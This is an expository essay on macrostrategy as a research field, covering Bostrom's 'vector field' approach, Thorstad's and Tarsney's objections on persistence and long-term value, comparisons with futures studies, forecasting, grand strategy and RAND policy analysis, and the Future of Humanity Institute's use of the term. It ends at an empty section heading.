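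In their notation, X is the emphasis a person now gives to some objective, such as economic equality, and Y is a set of special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The method is to find a fairly simple function f that gives the emphasis the person should adopt under Y. Suppose one voter gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 6. If f(X) = X + 1, they should move to 3 and 7. They still disagree about equality, but both can support a change in the same direction. The method fails if every ideology needs a different adjustment, because f is then just a list of separate answers.

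One pattern Bostrom and colleagues find is that superintelligence would expose everyone to risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be in danger if it went wrong, so anyone who cares at all about fairness should want her to receive some of the benefits if it goes well. Another pattern is that a small share of income can do far more good when the giver is very rich. It hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid or nothing, but 0.1% from an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Even people who care only slightly about generosity would then have a strong reason to make sure the share isn't zero. Bostrom and colleagues exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two rivals more reason to harm the other, they would not recommend that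 both attack.

Using a signpost means judging whether more of something would serve a fixed standard of value. With the vector field, one considers the same change in circumstances under different standards, which can lead to different advice. In 2014 Bostrom wanted AI to arrive more slowly, and a short delay matters little to a utilitarian thinking about millions of years. The vector field includes people who mainly want a longer life for themselves and their families, and some of them might die waiting for the medical advances that superintelligence could bring. The 2020 recommendations therefore include fast progress as well as safety.

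The arrows don't show how to weigh these aims against each other. One recommendation is to have a way to impose drastic measures, perhaps including worldwide surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Another is to avoid unnecessary concentrations of wealth and power. For a government deciding whether to join MacAskill and Assadi's world government, the first is a reason to join and the second is a reason not to.

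## The case for making big-picture strategy a research field

A government weighing worldwide surveillance against the risk of concentrating power could consult experts on policing, constitutional law and AI, but none of them is responsible for judging how the decision affects humanity's prospects over thousands of years. Bostrom and his colleagues thought this kind of judgement deserved its own field of research, which they came to call macrostrategy.

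### What the word covers

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg 2024), gives two definitions of macrostrategy. Bostrom's familiar definition concerns how present actions may be connected to humanity's long-term outcomes. Sandberg, who worked at the institute from its early years, offers "investigating which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. The same phrase heads the institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* gives almost the same definition as Bostrom's, but refers to actions influencing the future instead of being connected to it.

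Bostrom's definition covers any link between the present and the far future, even one that changes nobody's plans, so a more exact estimate of the chance of an asteroid strike would count. Under Sandberg's definition, the estimate would count only if it radically changed the value of a course of action. But Sandberg's definition also includes questions about how much is at stake, even when nobody can affect the answer, such as how many stars a civilization could ever reach. The research group's page also lists the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in so large a universe. The paradox is relevant because one possible answer is that civilizations tend to destroy themselves before they spread.

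The EA Forum entry is the most specific about what macrostrategists do. They assess general hypotheses, develop concepts such as existential risk, and analyse what future technologies could do. One such hypothesis is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology almost certainly devastates any civilization without the right kind of global coordination. The entry describes this work as more abstract than most research on choosing causes. For example, a macrostrategist might ask whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, while other researchers ask whether a particular AI charity should get the next million dollars.

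The research began before it was called macrostrategy. Sandberg says the word emerged only in FHI's later years, and Bostrom (2016) used it as the title of a talk at the Bank of England, *Macrostrategy*. The talk's abstract is mainly about people who want to maximize the expected value of the long-term consequences of their actions, especially altruists who count a benefit equally whenever it occurs. None of the three definitions requires that goal, so a government that cared only about its own citizens' descendants could study the same connections.

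### The argument

Sandberg writes that FHI rested on the assumptions that people could investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and that doing so could produce insights relevant to decisions. Part of the institute's work was to find out how far these assumptions were true. They give a reason to try the research but not to create a field for it. A fuller argument, partly reconstructed, might run as follows.

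1. Present actions can predictably affect long-term outcomes. (Greaves and MacAskill defend this for actions that affect persistent states.)
2. Analysis can uncover considerations that change decisions. (This is FHI's second assumption.)
3. The value of actions is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are worth many times more than the rest, so choosing the right aim beats refining the wrong one. (Sandberg says this of actions in many domains. Applying it to aims is a reconstruction.)
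4. Existing disciplines do not reward this work. (Sandberg says so of academic funders and careers.)
5. Researchers can build on the results and hand them over to others. (Sandberg describes the handing over. The building is a reconstruction.)
6. So big-picture strategy should be a research field of its own. (Reconstructed.)

The case for a separate field depends on the fourth and fifth premises. Someone could accept the first three and conclude only that philosophers and economists should spend more time on these questions.

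### Do effects last long enough?

The obvious objection to the first premise is that effects fade. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad looks for evidence in persistence studies, the branch of social science that traces the long-run effects of historical events. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted much longer, such as the plough's influence on how men and women divide their work, but these findings are few and contested. Thorstad adds that possible good and bad effects often roughly cancel out, much as in Greaves's case of the old lady crossing the road.

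Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calculates how slowly effects must fade for long-run projects to win. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on public health in poor countries, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with $1 million spent on reducing existential risk. Suppose that if everyone alive worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million pays for two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If survivors enjoy six billion years of healthy life every year, the expected benefit is

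2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts.

The effect lasts until a nullifying event, such as a later catastrophe that kills the survivors anyway or the arrival of another intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the effect lasts 1/r years on average and the total benefit is 0.00012/r. That exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. This threshold assumes that civilization never leaves the solar system. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the potential loss grows over time, and the project is the better choice as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.

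Tarsney deliberately chose figures unfavorable to the long-run project. If $1 million instead cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much welfare as today, the case for the project would hold even for a civilization that never left the solar system and faced a nullifying event every 170 years.

A second reply is that nobody knows r, and the low values contribute most to the project's average value. With space settlement and an r of one in a million, the project is worth about 47 million times as much as the health programme. A donor who gave that scenario only a one-in-100,000 chance, and thought the project worthless otherwise, would still value it at 470 times the health programme. Tarsney accepts that the calculation favours the long-run project but warns that this result may depend on fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of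 enormous payoffs determine the choice.

*High risk, low reward* shows a similar difficulty with simpler arithmetic. If each century is worth 1 and carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises it to 4.5, and eliminating this century's risk raises it to 5. Reducing this century's risk can therefore add at most one century of expected value, because the survivors still face the same risk in every later century.

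The best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the future would be worth 800 centuries, and halving this century's risk would add 100 centuries instead of half a century. *High risk, low reward* finds the hypothesis poorly supported. But whether risk will fall is a question macrostrategists would study, and in this example the answer changes the value of the same action 200-fold.

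So the objection leaves the first premise true of some actions and probably false of most. Thorstad thinks the search for dangerous asteroids may be one of the exceptions, since extinction is permanent, astronomers have good evidence about impacts, and Congress already had a workable programme to fund. For anything else, he wants longtermists to show case by case that the effects will last and that people can foresee them. A field that looked for further exceptions would be doing what he asks, as long as its researchers were willing to report finding none.

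### Can analysis find anything, and who would notice a mistake?

People can choose only from the options they have thought of. Thorstad imagines someone chased down an alley who could stop the attackers by breaking a weak steam pipe but has not thought of it. Likewise, there may be excellent ways to improve the far future that nobody has noticed. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research to find them. Thorstad replies that the value of this research depends on how likely it is to succeed and how good the new options would be. A few hours in a library may remedy shallow ignorance, but he is concerned with deeper kinds.

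The researchers get little feedback when they go wrong. Thorstad knows of only a few studies that check forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. Outside narrow areas of science, Thorstad knows of none that check forecasts over centuries. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts became less accurate and approached chance within five years, although Tarsney points out that they stayed significantly better than chance.

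A formula that Thorstad takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson shows how much weight a noisy forecast deserves. Suppose that, before seeing the forecast, a funder thinks an action is as likely to help as to harm. The funder should then multiply the forecast by

k = 1/(1 + error variance/prior variance),

where the prior variance measures how widely the values of such actions vary, and the error variance how widely forecasts miss. If the error variance is nine times the prior variance, k is one tenth, and a forecast of +100 becomes an estimate of +10. Better research would raise k, but researchers who never learn how wrong they were cannot easily tell what their k is.

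Mistakes in reasoning are easier to catch, because critics can find them without waiting to see what happens. In 2013 Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, even if people never left the Earth. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replied that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must stay below about two in a million, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. People today may be able to lower the risk in nearby centuries, but they have little control over the millions of centuries that follow.

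Thorstad needed only algebra to make this point, so researchers can correct some of the field's errors, though this correction took ten years. Algebra can't establish whether nullifying events come every thousand years or every million. Tarsney's r, the rate of these events, depends partly on how often alien civilizations arise, and plausible estimates of that span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

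### What finding the right aim is worth

Sandberg says one of FHI's guiding ideas is that importance is heavy-tailed in many domains. The philosopher Toby Ord found an example in global health, where programmes in poor countries differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a careless choice could lose 99% of the achievable benefit. An organization running a programme worth 10 could improve it by half, to 15, or switch to one worth 1,000. But nobody has measured a similar distribution for long-run projects, so applying the idea to them is a guess.

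Sandberg adds that finding the best action is worth effort of up to half the difference in value between the best action and the second best. He does not derive this figure, but it follows in a simple case. Suppose two options differ in value by D and each is equally likely to be the better one. A person who chooses blindly picks the worse option half the time, losing D/2 on average. An inquiry that always finds the better option prevents that loss, so it is worth up to D/2 in effort.

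People usually favour one option before they inquire, and few inquiries are perfect. Suppose the chooser thinks the favourite is better with probability q, which is at least a half. Choosing it loses (1 − q)D on average, so a perfect inquiry is worth only that much. If the inquiry gives the right answer with probability a, whichever option is better, following it loses (1 − a)D on average. The gain from inquiring is (a − q)D when a is greater than q. Otherwise it is zero, because the chooser should stick with the favourite whatever the inquiry finds.

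| Confidence in the favourite | Inquiry always right | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5D | 0.3D | 0.1D |
| 70% | 0.3D | 0.1D | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1D | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one half is therefore in the top corner of the table. Macrostrategists can reasonably say that their questions start near even odds, which puts those questions in the first row. But macrostrategists get little feedback, which suggests that their questions also belong towards the right-hand side.

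The share of a budget worth spending on inquiry depends on how much the options differ. Suppose a donor's whole budget would save 1,000 lives through one programme or 100 through another. Choosing at random saves 550 on average. If the donor spends a share c of the budget on an inquiry that is certain to identify the better programme, the rest saves 1,000 × (1 − c) lives, which is more than 550 as long as c is below 45%. If the second programme would save 900 lives, the inquiry is worth at most 5% of the budget. This is why Sandberg thinks it matters to find out whether importance is heavy-tailed in a given situation before deciding how long to spend choosing.

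With more than two options, a blind choice can lose, on average, more than half the gap between the best and the worst. If one programme would save 1,000 lives and nine others 100 each, a blind choice saves 190 on average and loses 90% of that gap. However, a longer list also creates more chances for error. When the estimates are noisy, the top-ranked option is often the most overrated.

### Why not leave it to existing fields?

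Sandberg says that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. In its early years the staff took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. They also found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, because the institute belonged to the philosophy faculty. Sandberg is not a neutral source, but his complaints are specific and fit what one would expect of a university organized by department.

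Still, some of the best work on the first premise appeared in ordinary philosophy journals. Tarsney published in *Synthese* and *High risk, low reward* appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, so philosophy does reward at least the theoretical part. Astronomers carried out the asteroid search, perhaps the clearest practical success. Established fields have data, demanding referees and many people eager to find errors in their colleagues' work, all of which may be missing from a small field whose members share a worldview and a few funders.

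A defender could answer that the gap is in comparing risks, which is no department's job. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact and an epidemiologist the chance of a pandemic, but someone else has to combine these estimates with a view about the value of the future and decide which risk deserves the money. This seems right, but a joint project between departments might fill the gap as well as a new field would. The fourth premise best supports funding people to work for years on questions that no department covers. Sandberg draws much the same lesson, that long-term and loosely restricted funding is worth more than big funding.

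The fifth premise offers another answer to the worry about isolation. Sandberg describes FHI as a greenhouse where researchers would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract others to it and then let it go. For example, they worked with the insurer Amlin to study whether the whole industry's reliance on the same imperfect catastrophe models could cause many companies to fail together. Another Oxford institute, which focused on economics, later helped continue the work. Specialists who inherit a topic can correct the generalists who started it. A finding that many people can use also justifies more research than any one of them would pay for. If an inquiry is worth $10,000 to each of 100 donors, it is worth $1 million to them together.

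But if topics leave a field once they mature, only those that nobody yet knows how to study remain. Outsiders will then find it hard to see progress, even when there has been a lot.

### How far it was a discipline

A discipline usually has shared problems, methods for working on them, standards for judging work, and a way to train newcomers. Macrostrategy had the shared problems. The EA Forum entry and FHI's page list much the same ones, and someone working on the vulnerable world hypothesis could expect colleagues to know why it mattered.

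Macrostrategy also had methods, though it borrowed most of them. Exploratory engineers apply known physics to machines nobody has built, to estimate the minimum that future technology could do. Researchers who study observation selection effects account for the fact that nobody survives to record a catastrophe that kills everyone, which makes the Earth's past look safer than it was. Ord, Sandberg and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand studied how to treat very small risks. If physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possible mistake matters more than the calculated figure. These techniques are useful, but a researcher who mastered them all might still not know how to determine whether faster economic growth is good.

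The case for the field was weakest on how to judge answers. From 2016 FHI said it chose questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to some useful new insight, but these criteria only help in choosing questions. Sandberg says people at the institute valued insight, intellectual honesty and wide interests over credentials and mainstream acceptance. Yet two honest and insightful people can still disagree about whether a project does more good than harm, and there was no agreed test to decide between them. The Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI, asked how research could change the world, but research can do that even if its argument is mistaken.

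FHI didn't start a training programme for young researchers until 2018. It lasted two years and was partly a response to job applicants who had seemed too absorbed in narrow topics. The institute also funded doctoral students across Oxford, but they took their degrees in subjects such as law, engineering and zoology. It relied heavily on selection, hiring people for two or three years at a time and offering extensions to perhaps 30% of them. One member told Sandberg that the place had depended "critically on having the right (rare) people and a particular intellectual culture". If so, a course or textbook could teach people the results of the research but might not enable them to produce more.

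## How macrostrategy differs from futures studies, forecasting, grand strategy and policy analysis

For decades before FHI opened, people had been studying the long-run future and advising governments on how to prepare for it. Futurists describe different ways the world could develop and help people decide which to aim for. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of particular events. Scholars of grand strategy study how states pursue their highest priorities over many years. Policy analysts compare a decision-maker's options. A group of them at RAND, an American research organization, tried to do this for decisions whose effects last for generations.

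The table compares these fields with macrostrategy. It simplifies all of them, and a single project can belong to two or three at once.

| Field | Whose interests count | Time horizon | Typical product | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures studies | Humankind, or a client | A few years to a century | Several contrasting scenarios | Something happens that no scenario included |
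| Forecasting | No view needed | Well tested only up to a few years | A probability | The event happens or doesn't, and the forecaster gets a score |
| Grand strategy | One state | Years to decades | A plan or guiding principle | The state fails to get what it wanted |
| Long-term policy analysis | Everyone with a stake, by several standards | 30 to 200 years | A near-term plan that does well in many futures | Someone finds a plausible future in which the plan fails |
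| Macrostrategy | Usually everyone who will ever live | Up to millions of years or more | An argument about which aims to pursue | Critics find a flaw in the argument |

### Whose interests count, and for how long

The sociologist Wendell Bell, who wrote a standard textbook, *Foundations of Futures Studies* (1997), thought futurists should study possible, probable and preferable futures, and that their work should serve the freedom and welfare of humankind. But many futurists work for a single client. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives the example of Shell, which responded quickly when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s because its managers had already considered scenarios that included a collapse.

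Grand strategists usually write about or work for one state. Silove (2018), in *Beyond the buzzword*, found broad agreement among scholars that grand strategy is long-term, concerns the state's highest priorities and draws on military, diplomatic and economic means. In *Article Review 93*, a review of Silove's article, Roland (2018) explains that "long-term" here means years or decades, and that all states put their own survival first. States can also have humanitarian aims. But suppose a country could keep its independence only by accepting a 0.1% chance of a war that would kill everyone. Its leaders might take that risk to save the state, whereas a macrostrategist would also count the people of every other country and all their possible descendants.

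Forecasters can leave questions of value to others, because the probability of a war is the same whether an arms dealer or an aid agency asks for it. Values affect only which questions people ask forecasters.

The RAND analysts come closest to macrostrategy. Lempert and colleagues define long-term policymaking as choosing between near-term options when events 30 or more years away significantly affect the choice. According to Brand's *Long-term Policy Analysis* (2004), their research centre looked 35 to 200 years ahead. In a trial study of economic growth and the environment, they judged each strategy by four standards. Two covered only the rich countries and two the whole world, and one of each pair gave weight to the environment. They wanted a plan that people with any of these standards could accept. Most macrostrategists instead begin with a single standard, on which future people count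 as much as present ones.

The time horizons differ greatly. On Greaves and colleagues' assumptions, only one in 5,000 of all expected future people will live in the next 200 years. The RAND analysts look less far ahead because they expect later generations to make their own decisions, so they try to leave those generations with good options. Macrostrategists can accept this reasoning for most purposes, but they look for exceptions such as extinction, which would leave no later generations to decide anything.

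### Scenarios, plans and arguments

Scenario planners begin with a decision, such as whether to build a factory. They list the forces that could affect it, pick out the most important and uncertain ones, and use these to write three or four contrasting stories. Then they test plans against the stories, and some also choose early signs to watch for so they can recognize which story is coming true. The Global Scenarios Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, wrote six stories about the 21st century. In one, a global civilization focuses on equity and the environment. In another, "Fortress World", authoritarian rulers protect small enclaves of wealth.

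Lempert and colleagues value such stories because they help people take unfamiliar futures seriously. But they object that any choice of a few stories is arbitrary and that planners have no systematic way to compare policies across them. If ten uncertain factors could each be high or low, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and four stories would cover less than 0.4% of them. Lempert and colleagues instead use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. They then search for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in as many of them as possible.

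Scholars disagree about what grand strategy is, and Silove found three meanings of the term. A grand plan is a detailed statement of a state's aims and means, such as NSC 68, the Truman administration's plan for resisting the Soviet Union. A grand principle is a general idea that guides policy, such as containing Soviet power. Grand behaviour is a lasting pattern in what a state does, whether or not anyone intended it.

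*What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018) describes grand strategy as a guide for individual foreign-policy decisions. Maxipok could similarly guide people who want to protect humanity's future, which makes it something like a grand principle. But no government acts for humanity as a whole, so nobody has the authority to turn maxipok into a grand plan.

Macrostrategists typically argue that one aim is better than another, and their arguments need not contain a scenario, a probability or a plan. For example, Bostrom claims that it would be safer to face superintelligence before nanotechnology, but he gives no dates and names no country. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide for people choosing careers, says such work is usually several steps away from anything policymakers could act on immediately.

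### How each field finds its mistakes

Forecasters get the clearest feedback. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. After studying political experts' forecasts, Tetlock helped lead a team in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored. The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters.

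In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend this method to much longer periods. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months going through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good estimates.

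The two groups did not converge. The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last two from a later check on the tournament's accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Event | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
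|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (it did) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about the danger from AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

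The experts' figures are only a partly independent check on macrostrategy. A commenter on the announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously. Question wording can also affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public put extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

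The later check covered the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts get 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

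Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so the scores are not yet a basis for deciding which group to trust about extinction. The next batch of questions will be settled in 2030, but a forecast that humanity will go extinct can't be scored if it comes true, because no one would be left to score it.

A macrostrategist may not need to know which group is right, because with trillions of future lives at stake, preventing extinction could be the top priority whether its probability is 1% or 6%. The disagreement matters more to someone weighing a technology's dangers against its benefits to people alive today.

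Scenario planners are harder to prove wrong than forecasters, because they don't claim that any of their scenarios will come true. If something happens that none of the scenarios included, that suggests the planners missed something, but the client may never learn whether better scenarios would have led to a better decision.

The results of a grand strategy can be observed, but people can argue for decades about what they mean. Lempert and colleagues say that containment worked almost exactly as intended after 40 years, and they credit good planning, skilful implementation and luck. Roland mentions a similar problem in Silove's account of grand principles. Several causes could have produced the same behaviour, so a historian can't easily show that a state acted because of a principle.

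The RAND analysts look for failures in advance. They would count their scenario software as a failure if it could not represent a plausible future that someone in the debate had suggested, or if the recommended plan turned out badly in a way they had not anticipated. They examined a well-known computer model that covers 162 countries but assumes that markets will work well throughout the 21st century. The model can't simulate a collapse of institutions, so nobody could use it to test whether a policy would prevent one.

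In the trial study, the most promising plan set environmental targets ten years ahead but relaxed them if they became too expensive. Lempert and colleagues asked advisers to suggest surprises that might make it fail. The advisers proposed a great technical advance, an epidemic that killed much of the population, and a future generation that didn't value the environment. The plan still did well in most futures, though the analysts admit that a longer search might have found a surprise that made it fail.

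Macrostrategists have less evidence to work with, and 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that they often won't be able to check their conclusions against reality. Macrostrategists could still borrow the RAND test and ask critics to describe a plausible future in which their advice does harm. A critic who succeeded might well have found a crucial consideration.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a government could double its spending on molecular nanotechnology, which would bring the first self-replicating machines forward from 2060 to 2050 (the figures are invented). Experts in the same field could reach different conclusions.

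A futurist might bring together scientists, officials and campaigners to write four scenarios about the machines, varying how fast they spread and how well countries cooperate. The group could find that an international inspection system would be useful in all four and advise the government to start one now. The group might never reach a conclusion about the extra money.

A forecaster might tell the government that doubling the budget would raise the chance of working machines by 2050 from 15% to 50%, and the chance of a global catastrophe by 2075 from 2% to 3%. Ministers would still have to decide whether having the benefits sooner is worth an extra percentage point of risk.

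The grand strategist would ask who will get the machines first. If a hostile power is likely to, the country should probably spend the money and share the technology only with allies. If the country has a secure lead, the money might be better spent on the navy.

A RAND analyst would compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. The table lists the payoffs of three plans in three futures.

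| Plan | Machines prove safe | Machines prove dangerous | A rival is close behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double spending | 100 | −100 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep spending level | 40 | 20 | −40 | 100 |
| Double spending, but cut it if safety tests fail | 80 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The last plan is not the best in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 20 below the best. Doubling spending unconditionally falls 120 short if the machines prove dangerous (20 − (−100) = 120). The analyst would therefore recommend the last plan as robust, meaning it performs reasonably well across many futures. Lempert and colleagues expect that robust plans will often be adaptive, like this one, so people can change course as they learn more.

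A macrostrategist could still object. Suppose that, compared with keeping spending level, the adaptive plan would save five million lives through earlier medical advances but raise the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Among the eight billion people now alive, that added risk means 800,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the five million lives saved. Including 100 trillion future people raises the expected loss to about ten billion lives, far more than the plan would save.

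As in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, the verdict would reverse again if having the machines sooner lowered some other extinction risk by more than that.

The RAND analyst could add a standard that counts all future people. If no plan then did well by every standard, the analyst would explain the conflict and leave the choice to the decision-makers. So the macrostrategist reaches a different answer mostly by using a longer time horizon and a particular standard of value, and much less by using a special method.

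### Which boundaries FHI drew

Sandberg says FHI's role at the Oxford Martin School was to scan the horizon for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes worked on more specific topics. Futurists and grand strategists also study broad questions, so breadth alone doesn't distinguish FHI's work from theirs.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) didn't clearly distinguish macrostrategy from these fields in its statements of purpose either. On its first website, in 2005, it said it aimed to become humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects, an aim that a futurist could share. At a strategy meeting in 2011, staff said FHI was primarily about improving the future, and in 2014 they noted that perhaps they should say "improving and understanding". FHI's page on its macrostrategy group lists topics, including game theory and human enhancement,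 but doesn't contrast the group's work with any other field. The detailed contrasts with futures studies, grand strategy and policy analysis are therefore mostly later reconstructions.

The distinction between macrostrategy and forecasting is a little clearer. Sandberg's final report discusses forecasting under applied epistemology, the study of how to form reliable beliefs in practice, and covers macrostrategy separately. The report dates from 2024, but this division fits how the institute had generally used forecasts, as evidence for larger questions. There were exceptions, such as a forecasting project that FHI researchers set up during the Covid-19 pandemic, which advised officials from several governments and had forecasts as a large part of its output.

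FHI used forecasts in its work on when advanced AI would arrive. Before founding the institute, Bostrom had predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how much computation a brain performs, and they can be wrong if better algorithms reduce the amount needed. FHI therefore also surveyed AI researchers about their expectations. According to Sandberg, it pioneered systematic surveys of this kind, which are now common practice.

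The surveys mainly found little consensus. Katja Grace and colleagues published one of the best known in 2017. Its combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, but the same chance of AI automating every job only within about 120 years. A machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording of the questions seems to have greatly affected the answers. Later surveys have typically found shorter timelines.

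Sandberg thinks there is good reason to doubt both the individual forecasts and the averages, but that it is still worth knowing what the people building AI believe and value. The lack of consensus was itself useful to macrostrategists because it was a reason not to rely on AI arriving late.

The Oxford Martin School drew FHI towards policy analysis. Under its director, Ian Goldin, researchers had to produce excellent research and also answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world. FHI later contributed to practical reports, including one in 2021 on how the United Kingdom could prepare for extreme risks. FHI's work was therefore less clearly separate from policy than 80,000 Hours suggests when it describes macrostrategy as several steps away from it.

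### How much the fields overlap

One could see macrostrategy as simply futures studies with a utilitarian standard. Bostrom published his early prediction about computing power in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, and Sandberg and others published a paper on humanity's long-term trajectories in *Foresight*, another futures journal. FHI also hosted the workshop that produced Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible AI futures much as scenario planners do. In Bell's terms, macrostrategists study possible and probable futures and then use utilitarianism to decide which are preferable.

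This description captures a lot, but it is too narrow because none of the definitions of macrostrategy requires utilitarianism. It is also too broad, because a futurist who described many desirable worlds in detail would not be doing macrostrategy without also asking how present actions could make them more or less likely.

The boundaries between the older fields are also blurry. Brand credits Herman Kahn of RAND with scenario planning, now a standard tool of futurists. The long-term policy analysts who criticize scenario planning are also from RAND. Lempert and colleagues use containment, a classic case of grand strategy, as an example of successful long-term policymaking.

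Philosophers interested in the far future have also studied RAND's methods. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough? Robust satisficing as a decision norm for long-term policy analysis* (2022) examines the rule behind plans like the adaptive one above. Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Robust satisficing means looking for a plan that is good enough across a wide range of futures.

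Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties. First, the rule may rely on probabilities that the analysts say they don't have. A plan that does well in 95 of 100 scenarios may be worse than one that does well in 60 if the five failures are much more likely than all the rest. Second, it is unclear why people should settle for good enough. Suppose a government accepts any plan whose regret never exceeds 30. It would accept a more bureaucratic version of the adaptive plan, worth 75, −5 and 35 in the three futures, with a regret of 25 in each, even though the original plan is better in every future.

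Lempert and colleagues compare plans by their regret, which would avoid this second problem because it favours the original plan. But this offers less help to someone who is clueless about the far future. For almost any plan, an imaginative critic can describe a chain of events in which it leads to extinction and some alternative does not. If the analysts include all these futures, every plan has enormous regret in at least one of them, and none is robust. If they leave some out as implausible, their advice depends on that judgement.

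Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful scenarios at first and removing them later if closer examination shows them to be implausible. This works for a future that breaks a known economic law, but it is much harder to apply to a claim about how a new technology will affect civilization over a million years.

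## Macrostrategy at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2014–2024

FHI researchers had been doing macrostrategy for about ten years before the institute publicly used the term. Sandberg says only that the term emerged in the later years, but FHI's notices and newsletters point to 2016. *Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, a notice with a deadline of 6 January 2016, advertised four research posts without using the word. One was for a "strong generalist" to study existential risk and decisions under deep uncertainty, on a project with European Research Council funding. In September 2017, FHI used money from the same project to advertise for a senior fellow in "AI Macrostrategy".

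Bostrom gave his talk at the Bank of England between those two notices, on 11 April 2016 (Bank of England, *One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom*, 2016). The Future of Humanity Institute used the word for the talk in its summer newsletter, and in its review of the year it put macrostrategy first among four core research areas, ahead of technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. Staff may well have used the word among themselves before any of this. The EA Forum entry on macrostrategy credits Bostrom with pioneering the field and lists only the Bank of England talk as further reading, so newcomers had no founding paper or textbook to start from.

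By April 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute also had a "Macrostrategy research group" of senior researchers, and it advertised that spring for someone to manage projects for the group. FHI had applied the term to older work too, giving *Superintelligence* and the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* as examples of macrostrategy in the 2017 notice.

### The mission statement and the agenda

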